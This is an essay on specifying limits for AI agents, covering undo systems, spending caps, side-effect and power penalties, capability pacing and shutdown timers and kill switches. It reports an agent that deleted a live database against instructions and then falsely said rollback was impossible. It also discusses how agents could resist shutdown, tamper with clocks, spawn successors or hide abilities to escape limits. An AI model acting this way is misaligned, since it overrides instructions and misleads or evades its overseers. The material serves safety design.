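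Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but it may not cover the fee or make up for the week without the money. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by choosing a new one, but a leaked medical history can't be replaced. Some actions also change class over time. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that online services tell the agent how long it has to undo each request.

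Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents use and put 115 of them in R4. The labels are uncertain. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as an outsider seeing a change and who can do the repair.

Their experiments also show that restoring the exact earlier state can do damage. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four variants of the test. In another, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a comparison with that state would have shown a complete success. An undo should aim for something closer to the world as it would have been without the agent's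 change, with everyone else's changes kept. A merge that removed only the agent's edit achieved this when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

### Undo systems in tests

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes undoing actions where possible and otherwise limiting the damage in advance, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services. The system saves the state, tries a repair of at most 20 commands, and undoes everything if a severity score has risen. It solved nine of 13 test problems, compared with three when it retried without undoing its failed attempts and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is old, but the difference makes sense, since each failed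 repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. Failed repairs remain common with newer models. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the agents fixed between 40% and 79% of the failures.

The proof that STRATUS never leaves a service worse off assumes that every undo works exactly and that nobody else is changing the service. STRATUS partly enforces the first assumption by refusing any command without an undo and by turning deletions into moves to a backup disk. Neither assumption is safe in general. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that have acted since.

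The third approach is to delay actions that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change files in a private copy and holds its messages and requests in an outbox. Software checks the whole task before releasing anything, but a message still can't be undone after its release. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every forbidden effect in time, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. The team wrote the workflows around the risks the system was built to catch, so 45 out of 45 probably overstates how well it works.

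Recovery also requires knowing what happened. Suppose the software agent pays a bill and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it retries, it may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested small language models on faults of this kind. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without a fault, but when a fault occurred they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request prevents duplicates, but only if the server uses the key to recognise repeats. Commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

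A well-known accident involved the same kind of ignorance. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Despite instructions to change nothing, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The data had been recoverable all along, but Lemkin nearly gave up on it because the agent was wrong. A specification should therefore rely on a restoration that people have tested, and never on the agent's own account of what it can undo. In August 2025, Rubrik, a data-security company, launched a product for undoing agents' mistakes and pointed to cases of deleted production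 data, according to Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025).

### Irreversibility as the centre of AI safety

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose basing all of AI safety on this idea. They argue that nobody can prove that a capable AI will always be correct, and that societies stay safe by ensuring that no single point of failure can cause irreversible harm. They don't consider low error rates sufficient, because small risks add up when a system acts often.

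One proposal defines a decision as irreversible if reversing it has a large expected cost, as with the use of force or the release of self-spreading code. It would prohibit any AI from carrying out irreversible decisions on its own authority, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or computing clusters, or expanding its own abilities and permissions faster than a fixed rate without outside approval. Its main theorem is that under these limits, the most powerful decision-maker in the system remains human.

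I don't think the proof works. The limits are supposed to put a ceiling on an AI's power, but the proof doesn't establish that this ceiling is below the power of the human institutions. A cap on the *rate* of self-expansion also doesn't produce a ceiling, because an AI that may grow by $\varepsilon$ a day can grow by $\varepsilon t$ in $t$ days, which eventually exceeds any level.

The limits are also hard to apply. Shu and Wei don't say how large a cost makes a decision irreversible, and their critical resources include energy controls, so the limits would rule out the grid controller. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated their measure of power, and they expect organisations to weaken the limits in small steps that each look reasonable. A person who approves an AI's decisions under time pressure may have formal authority but no real control.

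Judging decisions one at a time also misses damage that builds up gradually, such as the wear on an overheated transformer. A requirement on the states the system may bring about covers this case if the world model tracks the wear.

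## Limiting resources, side effects and power

A system can gain a great deal of control without doing anything irreversible. Suppose the grid controller signs contracts for every privately owned battery in its region, each cancellable with a week's notice. The controller's owner could reverse this by cancelling them all, but until the contracts end, nobody else can balance the grid.

Some limits on resources, side effects and power are much easier to check than others. Checking a cap on money only requires keeping a running total. Checking a limit on total side effects is harder, because it requires comparing the world as it is with the world as it would have been if the system had not acted. A limit on power is the hardest of the three to check, because power includes things a system could do but never does.

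### A cap as an invariant on a counter

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write a resource limit as

$$\forall i:\ c_i(t) \le b_i,$$

where $c_i(t)$ is how much of resource $i$ an agent has consumed by time $t$ and $b_i$ is its budget. The resource could be money, computing time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The same formula works for energy, and for memory, permissions or running copies if $c_i$ is the amount currently in use.

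Checking the total before each payment can fail to enforce a spending cap when a software agent runs several programs at once. Suppose the agent has spent 480 of its 500 pounds, and two of its programs each try to rent a machine for 15 pounds. Each program checks the total at the same moment and goes ahead because 480 plus 15 is below 500. Both then pay, which brings the total to 510 pounds. If 50 programs had done this, the total would have been 1,230 pounds.

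The repair is to reserve the money first. Let $s$ be the amount spent and $r$ the amount reserved. The invariant is

$$s + r \le 500,$$

and only three operations may change the counters:

- To reserve $x$ pounds, the software adds $x$ to $r$ if $s + r + x \le 500$, and otherwise refuses. The check and the addition happen as one indivisible step.
- To settle a charge of $y \le x$, it subtracts $x$ from $r$ and adds $y$ to $s$.
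- To cancel, it subtracts $x$ from $r$.

Both counters start at 0. The check ensures that a reservation preserves the invariant. Settling changes the sum by $y - x$, which is never positive, and cancelling lowers the sum. The cap therefore holds for any number of programs acting in any order. In the example, one program's reservation raises the total to 495, and the check rejects the other program's.

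The proof assumes that no charge exceeds its reservation, so an agent renting a machine should reserve one hour at a time, and the provider should switch the machine off when a reservation fails. If a program pays and then crashes before settling, the reservation has to stay until the provider confirms the charge, because releasing it would let another program spend money the agent already owes. A strict cap therefore sometimes leaves part of the budget unusable.

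A verifier can prove a resource bound for some programs before they run, but no method can find a bound for every program that has one. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost showed how to prove bounds on memory use in *Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage for First-Order Functional Programs* (2003). Their method attaches credits to each piece of data and checks that the program always has enough credits to cover the memory it requests. The result is a formula such as "three memory cells per customer record, plus ten", which gives 3,010 cells for 1,000 records.

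Metered execution works for any program. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, deducts "gas" for each operation and stops a program that reaches its limit. It then undoes the program's changes to the ledger but keeps the fee. Stopping an AI agent partway through a task may leave effects that are harder to undo, such as emails it has already sent.

### Budgets for AI agents

In late 2025, engineers deployed a research system with four AI agents, two of which got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan use this case to argue for formal budgets. They compared eight popular frameworks for building agents and found that all could limit iterations and running time, but none offered a cost budget. Telling a model its budget isn't enough either, because earlier research found that language models often exceed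 tight token budgets.

Their contracts reserve resources when a task starts, track consumption, and end the task when any budget runs out. When an agent delegates work, the helper's budget comes out of its own. If a software agent with 500 pounds gives one helper 200 and another 150, it keeps 150, and the helpers can pass on only what they received. In experiments, contracts cut token use by 90% in workflows that repeat a step until the result is good enough, and no delegated budget exceeded its parent's.

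The definition has a small flaw that shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The constraint allows consumption to equal the budget, but the contract counts as violated as soon as the two are equal. An agent that spends exactly its budget of 500 pounds therefore violates its contract even though it meets the constraint.

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, enforces caps partly through the compiler. It uses affine types in the programming language Rust, which let a program use a value at most once. If the budget is such a value, a program that spends the same money twice won't compile. The cost of a call to a language model isn't known at compile time, so the software also needs an estimate. Estimates can be wrong when prices change. For example, reusing a stored prompt can cost a tenth of the normal input price. An estimate that is too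 high is safe but wasteful, while one that is too low can break the cap.

There is still little evidence for this design. In one test with a very small budget, Token Budgets and Agent Contracts both refused all 30 calls before contacting the provider, which shows only that they can refuse calls. With a larger budget, Token Budgets completed all 90 runs within its cap, but the tasks were ones that end on their own. The planned comparison failed because a new version of Agent Contracts had renamed its settings.

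### Limits on total side effects

A spending cap says nothing about what the agent does with the money. For 500 pounds, it could rent enough machines to flood a hospital's website with requests. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's low-impact proposals of 2017 would limit the overall change that an AI makes to the world, without listing the changes that matter. The AI maximises

$$u - \mu R,$$

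where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures how different the world is from one in which nobody switched the AI on, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. One way to define $R$ is to compare a huge number of varied statistics about the world, such as air pressures and share prices. Another is to ask how easily an observer could tell from the state of the world whether the AI had been on. The designers would start with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful.

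Penalising an AI for how much it changes the world also penalises useful work. For example, an AI that prevents a blackout changes what millions of people do that evening, so it would receive a heavy penalty under a good measure of total change.

Attainable utility preservation measures something narrower, the change in an agent's own ability to pursue other goals. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

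$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued only that goal. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do if it did nothing at this step instead, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The absolute value bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Suppose the grid controller could score 10, 20 and 5 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, and 14, 26 and 5 if it took over another battery. The average change is $(4+6+0)/3$, or about 3.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the controller will take over the battery only if doing so adds more than this to its task reward.

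The auxiliary goals can be random. In tests on five small grid worlds, agents given such goals finished their tasks and avoided the side effects. In one world, the agent could disable an off-switch. An agent penalized only for losing abilities disabled it, because staying on increased what it could do, while an agent also penalized for gaining abilities left it alone.

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in SafeLife, a set of much larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent has to create or remove some patterns, and any disturbance it causes to others is a side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is encouraging,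 but a goal that works in a puzzle may miss what matters in a city. A guarantee would also need a cap instead of a penalty, as with relative reachability.

That cap has to apply to the whole deployment. If it instead let the agent increase its abilities at each step by 0.001% compared with doing nothing at that step, the agent could more than double them over the grid controller's 86,400 steps.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

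The same idea yields a definition of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over reward functions, $V^*_R(s)$ is the best total score an agent could achieve from $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state's power is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't influence that reward, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

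In a simple case, an agent chooses one of $k$ places and stays there forever. If the reward of each place is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the power of the starting state is the expected value of the best reward:

$$\text{POWER} \approx \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With one option this is 0.5, with three it is 0.75, and with nine it is 0.9.

The main theorem is about which actions are optimal. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If any ten different rewards are assigned to the ten final states in every possible order, the shutdown state gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements, so a patient agent should stay on in the other nine tenths. The theorem extends this argument to more complicated worlds where the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. For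 any reward function, the action with more options is at least as good as the other in at least half of the rearranged versions.

The proof assumes a finite world that the agent observes fully, a policy that is exactly optimal, and enough symmetry for one set of options to contain a copy of another. "Most" means most rearrangements of a reward function. Developers don't choose reward functions by rearranging them at random, and training doesn't produce optimal policies, so critics object that little about trained systems follows from the theorem. Turner himself has warned against using it as evidence about them. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) argues that agents with random desires tend to favour choices that keep options open, but that this gives at best weak support to the prediction that a superintelligent AI would be catastrophic.

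Later work has weakened some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that a similar tendency follows for any decision procedure that its designers can easily redirect from one target to another. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) proves that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including one about how probable each goal is. Whether real training satisfies those assumptions is still an open question.

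A specification writer can use the definition without settling this dispute. The theorem concerns whether systems will tend to seek power, but a cap on power applies whether they do or not. Verification is the harder problem, because finding a plan that achieves a goal gives only a lower limit on the system's power. Proving a cap requires showing that *no* plan does better, for every goal under consideration, which takes much more work than checking the one policy the system will follow. The result also depends on $\mathcal{D}$, so a controller that could black out a city but cannot earn money looks weak if most of the goals involve money.

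### What escapes each limit

An agent can stay within a limit by having something else act for it. Suppose the software agent rents a machine and starts a second agent there. A budget still works well as long as the second agent can spend only what the first gives it. Attainable utility preservation fails because it measures only the first agent's abilities, as Armstrong pointed out in a series of posts in 2020. The first agent could build the second to work on the main task and refuse to help with any auxiliary goal. However powerful the second agent becomes, the first agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals barely changes, and if it starts to improve, the second agent can hinder the first. The penalty therefore stays near zero even when the second agent has very large effects on the world.

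Other escapes affect all these limits to some extent.

| Escape | Example | What a better meter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed or stolen computing | The agent runs programs on free trial accounts or a hacked server | Meters in data centres or chips cover this, but only on machines that have them |
| A helpful person | An engineer buys a server for the agent with a company card | It can count purchases that people declare, but not favours |
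| Influence without ownership | Every electricity trader follows the controller's demand forecast | Nothing, because the controller spends and owns nothing |
| Many small systems | 200 agents with 500 pounds each buy up the same scarce part | A shared meter covers agents with a known common owner, but not strangers' agents that act alike |

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an extreme case of small systems acting together. A laser could destroy an asteroid approaching Earth if somebody knew where to aim it. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each assumes that nobody will read the other's answer. With only one coordinate, the laser would almost certainly miss, so each AI predicts that its own answer will have almost no impact. When people read both answers, they can aim the laser and destroy the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way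 to gain large benefits from low-impact AIs, but two AIs could cause a disaster in the same way.

To limit what a system achieves through people, a verifier needs a model of society that can predict how traders respond to a forecast and whether the engineer would have bought the server anyway. There is so much Knightian uncertainty about people's responses that few useful systems would pass verification. Measuring what a system controls, instead of what it owns, is often more practical. For the grid controller, the cap could cover the share of the region's batteries it controls, including those it only has under contract. This would prevent the takeover by contract, but not the influence of the forecast.

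### Limiting capability itself

A more drastic approach limits how capable an AI may be, instead of what it may spend or control. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. The limits are meant to keep people in control, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke a limit.

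Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives each one the probability $p_j$ after reading those before it, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p_j, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A lower loss, $L$, means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from improvements in prediction. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

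This limit is appealing for verification because it needs only the AI and a text, not a world model. But everyone has to use the same text and measure its length in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of $-\ln p_j$ is 140 for both. If one splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

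Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, so it passes every limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow development and could be improved over time.

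An alternative is to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A company could evade the cap by describing this work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer a definition that counts too much over one that counts too little. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would leave no exempt computing power for safety work.

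In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the exchange of data but objected to basing a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss measures a model after its first stage of training, on text, and misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would hit a loss-based limit sooner, although it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

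Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing systems that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure reliably. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising evaluations, and a model that recognised one could hide what it can do.

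## Guaranteeing that the system stops

An operator who finds that a system has escaped one of its limits needs a way to end the deployment, such as an off switch. But a capable agent may have a reason to interfere with the switch. If its objective is to finish a task, it does better by blocking the switch than by letting somebody turn it off halfway. If designers give it a high score for being off, it gains by getting somebody to press the switch. Researchers have tried to balance the scores for finishing the task and being off so that the agent is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, but this has proved difficult.

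### A timer in place of an off switch

Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer, which stops the system after a fixed period whether or not anyone has intervened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has often remarked that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Dalrymple answers that a robot due to shut down tomorrow can still fetch the coffee today.

Suppose the agent's objective adds up its rewards until a fixed step $T$:

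$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t.$$

Nothing that happens after step $T$ can change $U$, so the agent has no reason to prefer surviving past $T$. If surviving means giving up any reward, trying to survive lowers its score.

The agent still has a reason to avoid being switched off *early*. For example, a grid controller whose objective ends at midnight would lose nine hours of reward if it were switched off at 3 p.m. But the timer limits this incentive. If the reward per step is between 0 and $r_{\max}$, staying on after step $t$ adds at most $(T-t)\,r_{\max}$, which shrinks to 0 as $t$ approaches the deadline $T$.

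Gaining power must also produce a net benefit before the deadline to be worthwhile. If the controller loses 10 points by taking over another battery and then earns 1 point an hour from it, the takeover is worthwhile only with more than ten hours left. A controller with a 24-hour limit gains nothing from a scheme that needs three weeks to produce a net benefit. Dalrymple adds that a timer lets people change course at regular intervals, provided the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact.

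### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the agent places no value on later events, but training may not produce such an agent. A neural network trained on 24-hour runs might learn to keep the batteries in good condition, which is a goal without a deadline. Developers could also cause the problem by keeping the version with the best results over a month, because this favours a version that spends part of today preparing for tomorrow's run.

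A controller rewarded only for profit made before midnight would sell all the stored electricity just before then, so engineers sometimes deliberately add a reward for future value. A common choice is to reward the charge left at midnight. This is fairly safe, because that charge doesn't depend on whether the controller keeps running afterwards. Rewarding tomorrow's expected profit would be riskier, because the controller might raise that profit by staying on.

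The argument also assumes that the agent leaves no successor. A controller with the right objective has no reason to build something that outlasts it, but it could do so incidentally. For example, it might start a helper program to forecast demand. If the helper is a capable agent with no deadline, it has all the incentives that the timer removed from the controller.

Finally, the argument depends on a trusted clock. If the objective ends when the controller's own clock reads midnight, the controller gains by setting the clock back. Designers can avoid this by counting steps somewhere the controller cannot write to. The timer that cuts the power needs the same protection. Computers often set their clocks from network messages, which an attacker may be able to forge.

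### Proving that a program ends

A specification writer who doubts these assumptions can ask for a proof that the program will stop whatever its objective is. Suppose the software agent has 40 requests to send and may try each one up to four times:

```
n = 40;  r = 3
while n > 0:
    if send(n) succeeds or r == 0:
        n = n - 1;  r = 3
    else:
        r = r - 1
```

Here $n$ is the number of requests left and $r$ is the number of retries left for the current one. Neither falls on every pass through the loop, since $n$ often stays the same and $r$ goes back up to 3. But this combination does:

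$$f(n,r) = 4(n-1) + r + 1.$$

A failed attempt with retries left lowers $f$ by 1, and moving on to the next request lowers it by $r+1$. Since $f$ starts at 160 and never falls below 0, the loop ends within 160 passes. A function like $f$, which takes whole-number values and falls on every pass but can't fall forever, is called a ranking function. Alan Turing described the method in 1949. The proof assumes that each pass ends, so `send` needs its own time limit. If that limit is ten seconds, the attempts take at most 1,600 seconds in total.

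Chance can make a ranking function impossible. Suppose the agent works through a queue of 40 requests, and each pass either completes one, with probability 0.7, or brings in a new one, with probability 0.3. The queue could keep growing for any length of time. On average, though, it shrinks by 0.4 requests per pass. A *ranking supermartingale* is a score that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon$ on every pass. The loop then stops with probability 1, and

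$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of passes}] \le \frac{f(s_0)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{40}{0.4} = 100.$$

The chance of the loop still running after 10,000 passes is therefore at most 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The certificates that bound the probability of harm are similar, but they require only that their score not rise.

Stopping with probability 1 is a weak guarantee unless the time is also bounded. If each pass of the loop had a 0.5 probability of completing a request and a 0.5 probability of receiving one, the loop would still stop with probability 1. But the expected number of passes would be infinite, and the loop would have about a 3% chance of still running after a million passes.

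A hard limit on steps, or "fuel", avoids this analysis, as Ethereum's gas does. The remaining fuel is a ranking function for any program, even a neural network that nobody understands.

A hardware watchdog is a timer circuit outside the program. Ordinarily, the program must send it a signal every second or so, and the circuit restarts the machine if the signals stop. This catches a frozen program but not one that keeps sending signals when it should have stopped. To guarantee stopping, the circuit must count down from a value engineers set before the program starts, ignore anything the program sends, and cut the power at zero and keep it off. Engineers then have to verify only the circuit and its connection to the power supply.

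### Why undecidability doesn't prevent these proofs

No procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 work. But a verifier can avoid this limit by rejecting any program without a proof that it halts, and developers can write their program with a ranking function in mind.

Linux already requires a checker to establish that small programs will end before users can load them into the core of the operating system. The checker rejects some programs that would end, and their developers rewrite them until they pass.

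A programming language in which every program halts can't express every computation that halts. For example, it generally can't express its own interpreter. This rarely matters in practice, because a programmer can add a fuel limit far above anything the task should need.

### Four things called stopping

A proof that the software agent's program ends by six o'clock doesn't establish that everything the agent started will end by then. Suppose that at ten to six the agent schedules a job with its cloud provider that will rent a machine and email a report to customers every night at two. "Stopping" could then mean any of four things.

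| What has to stop | The agent after six o'clock | What can guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | Its model and program are no longer running | A ranking function, a fuel limit or a watchdog |
| The actuators | It sends no new requests | A block on its network connection |
| The processes it started | The job still runs every night | A deadline that every process inherits |
| The effects | Customers still act on reports they have read | Usually nothing, so the specification must limit the effects themselves |

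The provider could enforce inherited deadlines with a simple rule. If $d(p)$ is the time by which process $p$ must end, then any process $q$ that $p$ starts must satisfy

$$d(q) \le d(p).$$

If the agent's own deadline is six o'clock, every process it starts, directly or indirectly, must also end by six. The provider would have to treat scheduled jobs as processes and refuse any set to run after six. The rule applies only to the provider's machines, so a job that the agent persuades an employee to run on a laptop has no deadline.

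It is harder to contain a system's effects than to stop the system, since most useful actions have some lasting effect. A guarantee that the system stops therefore can't replace a cap on harm or a requirement that people can reverse what the system did. The world model also has to include effects that appear after the system stops.

### When stopping is dangerous

If a car's driving software stops at 110 kilometres per hour on a motorway, nobody is steering. The problem with halting the grid controller is less obvious. Suppose the grid's frequency drops, and the controller orders its batteries to discharge at 200 megawatts and then halts. The batteries may keep following that order. If they hold 50 megawatt-hours, they run out after 15 minutes, and the grid suddenly loses 200 megawatts.

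For systems like these, the requirement should be to reach a safe state within $t$ seconds of a stop order and remain there:

$$\Box(\text{stop order} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le t}\,\Box\,\text{safe}).$$

The inner $\Box$ lasts until people restart the system. The deadline makes this a safety property in the strict sense. The other prohibitions must still apply while the system is reaching the safe state, or the car could meet its deadline by swerving across two lanes of traffic.

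SAE International's J3016 standard for automated driving calls such a state a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Depending on the fault, the car might stop in its lane or leave traffic first. At the standard's two highest levels of automation, the car has to reach this condition without relying on a person to take over.

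Which state is safe depends on facts that the system may get wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here the safest action was to stay still.

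A deadline also restricts what the system may do before anyone orders it to stop. Suppose the car may stop only on a hard shoulder, and it approaches a two-kilometre tunnel that has none. Driving through the tunnel at 80 kilometres per hour takes 90 seconds, so a car with a 60-second deadline must not enter. Similarly, the grid controller must never put the grid in a condition from which a safe handover would take longer than $t$.

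The specification writer must also decide what brings the system to its safe state. If the operators order a stop because they suspect the AI is misbehaving, they shouldn't rely on it to carry out the stop. A simpler backup controller could take over, as long as it can reach the safe state from any condition in which the AI might leave the grid or the car.

### What a 35-second halt guarantees

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every OpenAI research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next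 time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

The design has two clear strengths. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because separate software refuses the requests. It also fails closed, so the software refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This default is sensible for research jobs but could be dangerous for a model steering a car.

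The figure covers only the first of the four kinds of stopping, and only for the model itself. A program that an agent started earlier can keep running without further output from the model, so other controls have to end it. At 100 tokens per second, an agent could also write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for a fairly long script. The 35-second maximum is also a company's report about its own infrastructure, which is weaker evidence than a bound that a verifier has proved.

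The clock also starts only when somebody, or some monitor, decides to intervene. An incident in September 2026 shows how much time can pass outside that window. As described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt would have cut the total from as much as 2 hours 48 minutes to under 19 minutes, and nearly all of the remaining time would have been spent on noticing the problem and responding to the alert. An operator who wants a bound on the whole delay needs to bound

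$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}},$$

and the first term is the hardest, since a monitor may never notice some kinds of misbehaviour.

### Permission that expires

If a system needs regular renewal of its permission to run, it will stop when that permission isn't renewed, even if nobody has noticed a problem. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building such checks into hardware. The chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification, and a "provable contract" in secure hardware would check each action against the rules before allowing it. These rules can include an expiry date. Omohundro discusses this kind of "mortal" AI in the Future of Life Institute interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

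In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a version based on metering. A regulator or other authority licenses a set amount of computation, after which the chip needs new permission. If the amounts are small, the authority can turn a model off by withholding the next licence. The chip could hold a counter and a key for checking the authority's digital signature. A valid licence tops up the counter, each operation lowers it, and the chip stops when it reaches zero. Each licence also needs a serial number so that the user can't submit the same one twice.

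An AI can defeat a remote kill switch by blocking the authority's message, but if it blocks the messages that renew an expiring licence, the chip stops when the licence runs out. Metering the licence by operations also removes the need for a trusted clock, though the stopping time then depends on how fast the chip runs. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second uses up a licence for $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in an hour. At a tenth of the speed, the same licence lasts ten hours.

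Aguirre notes that phones already have comparable features, such as locks that make them useless to a thief, and argues that the relevant AI chips already contain what a first version needs. The scheme's weak point is that a model copied to unlicensed chips would keep running, so Tegmark and Omohundro want every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce the same standards.

The same default can apply to the safety case itself, with a certificate that lapses each day unless the controller passes verification again. Old evidence can become outdated. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a failure rate measured earlier may no longer hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts a looser form of this principle for training.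 It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as something to work towards.

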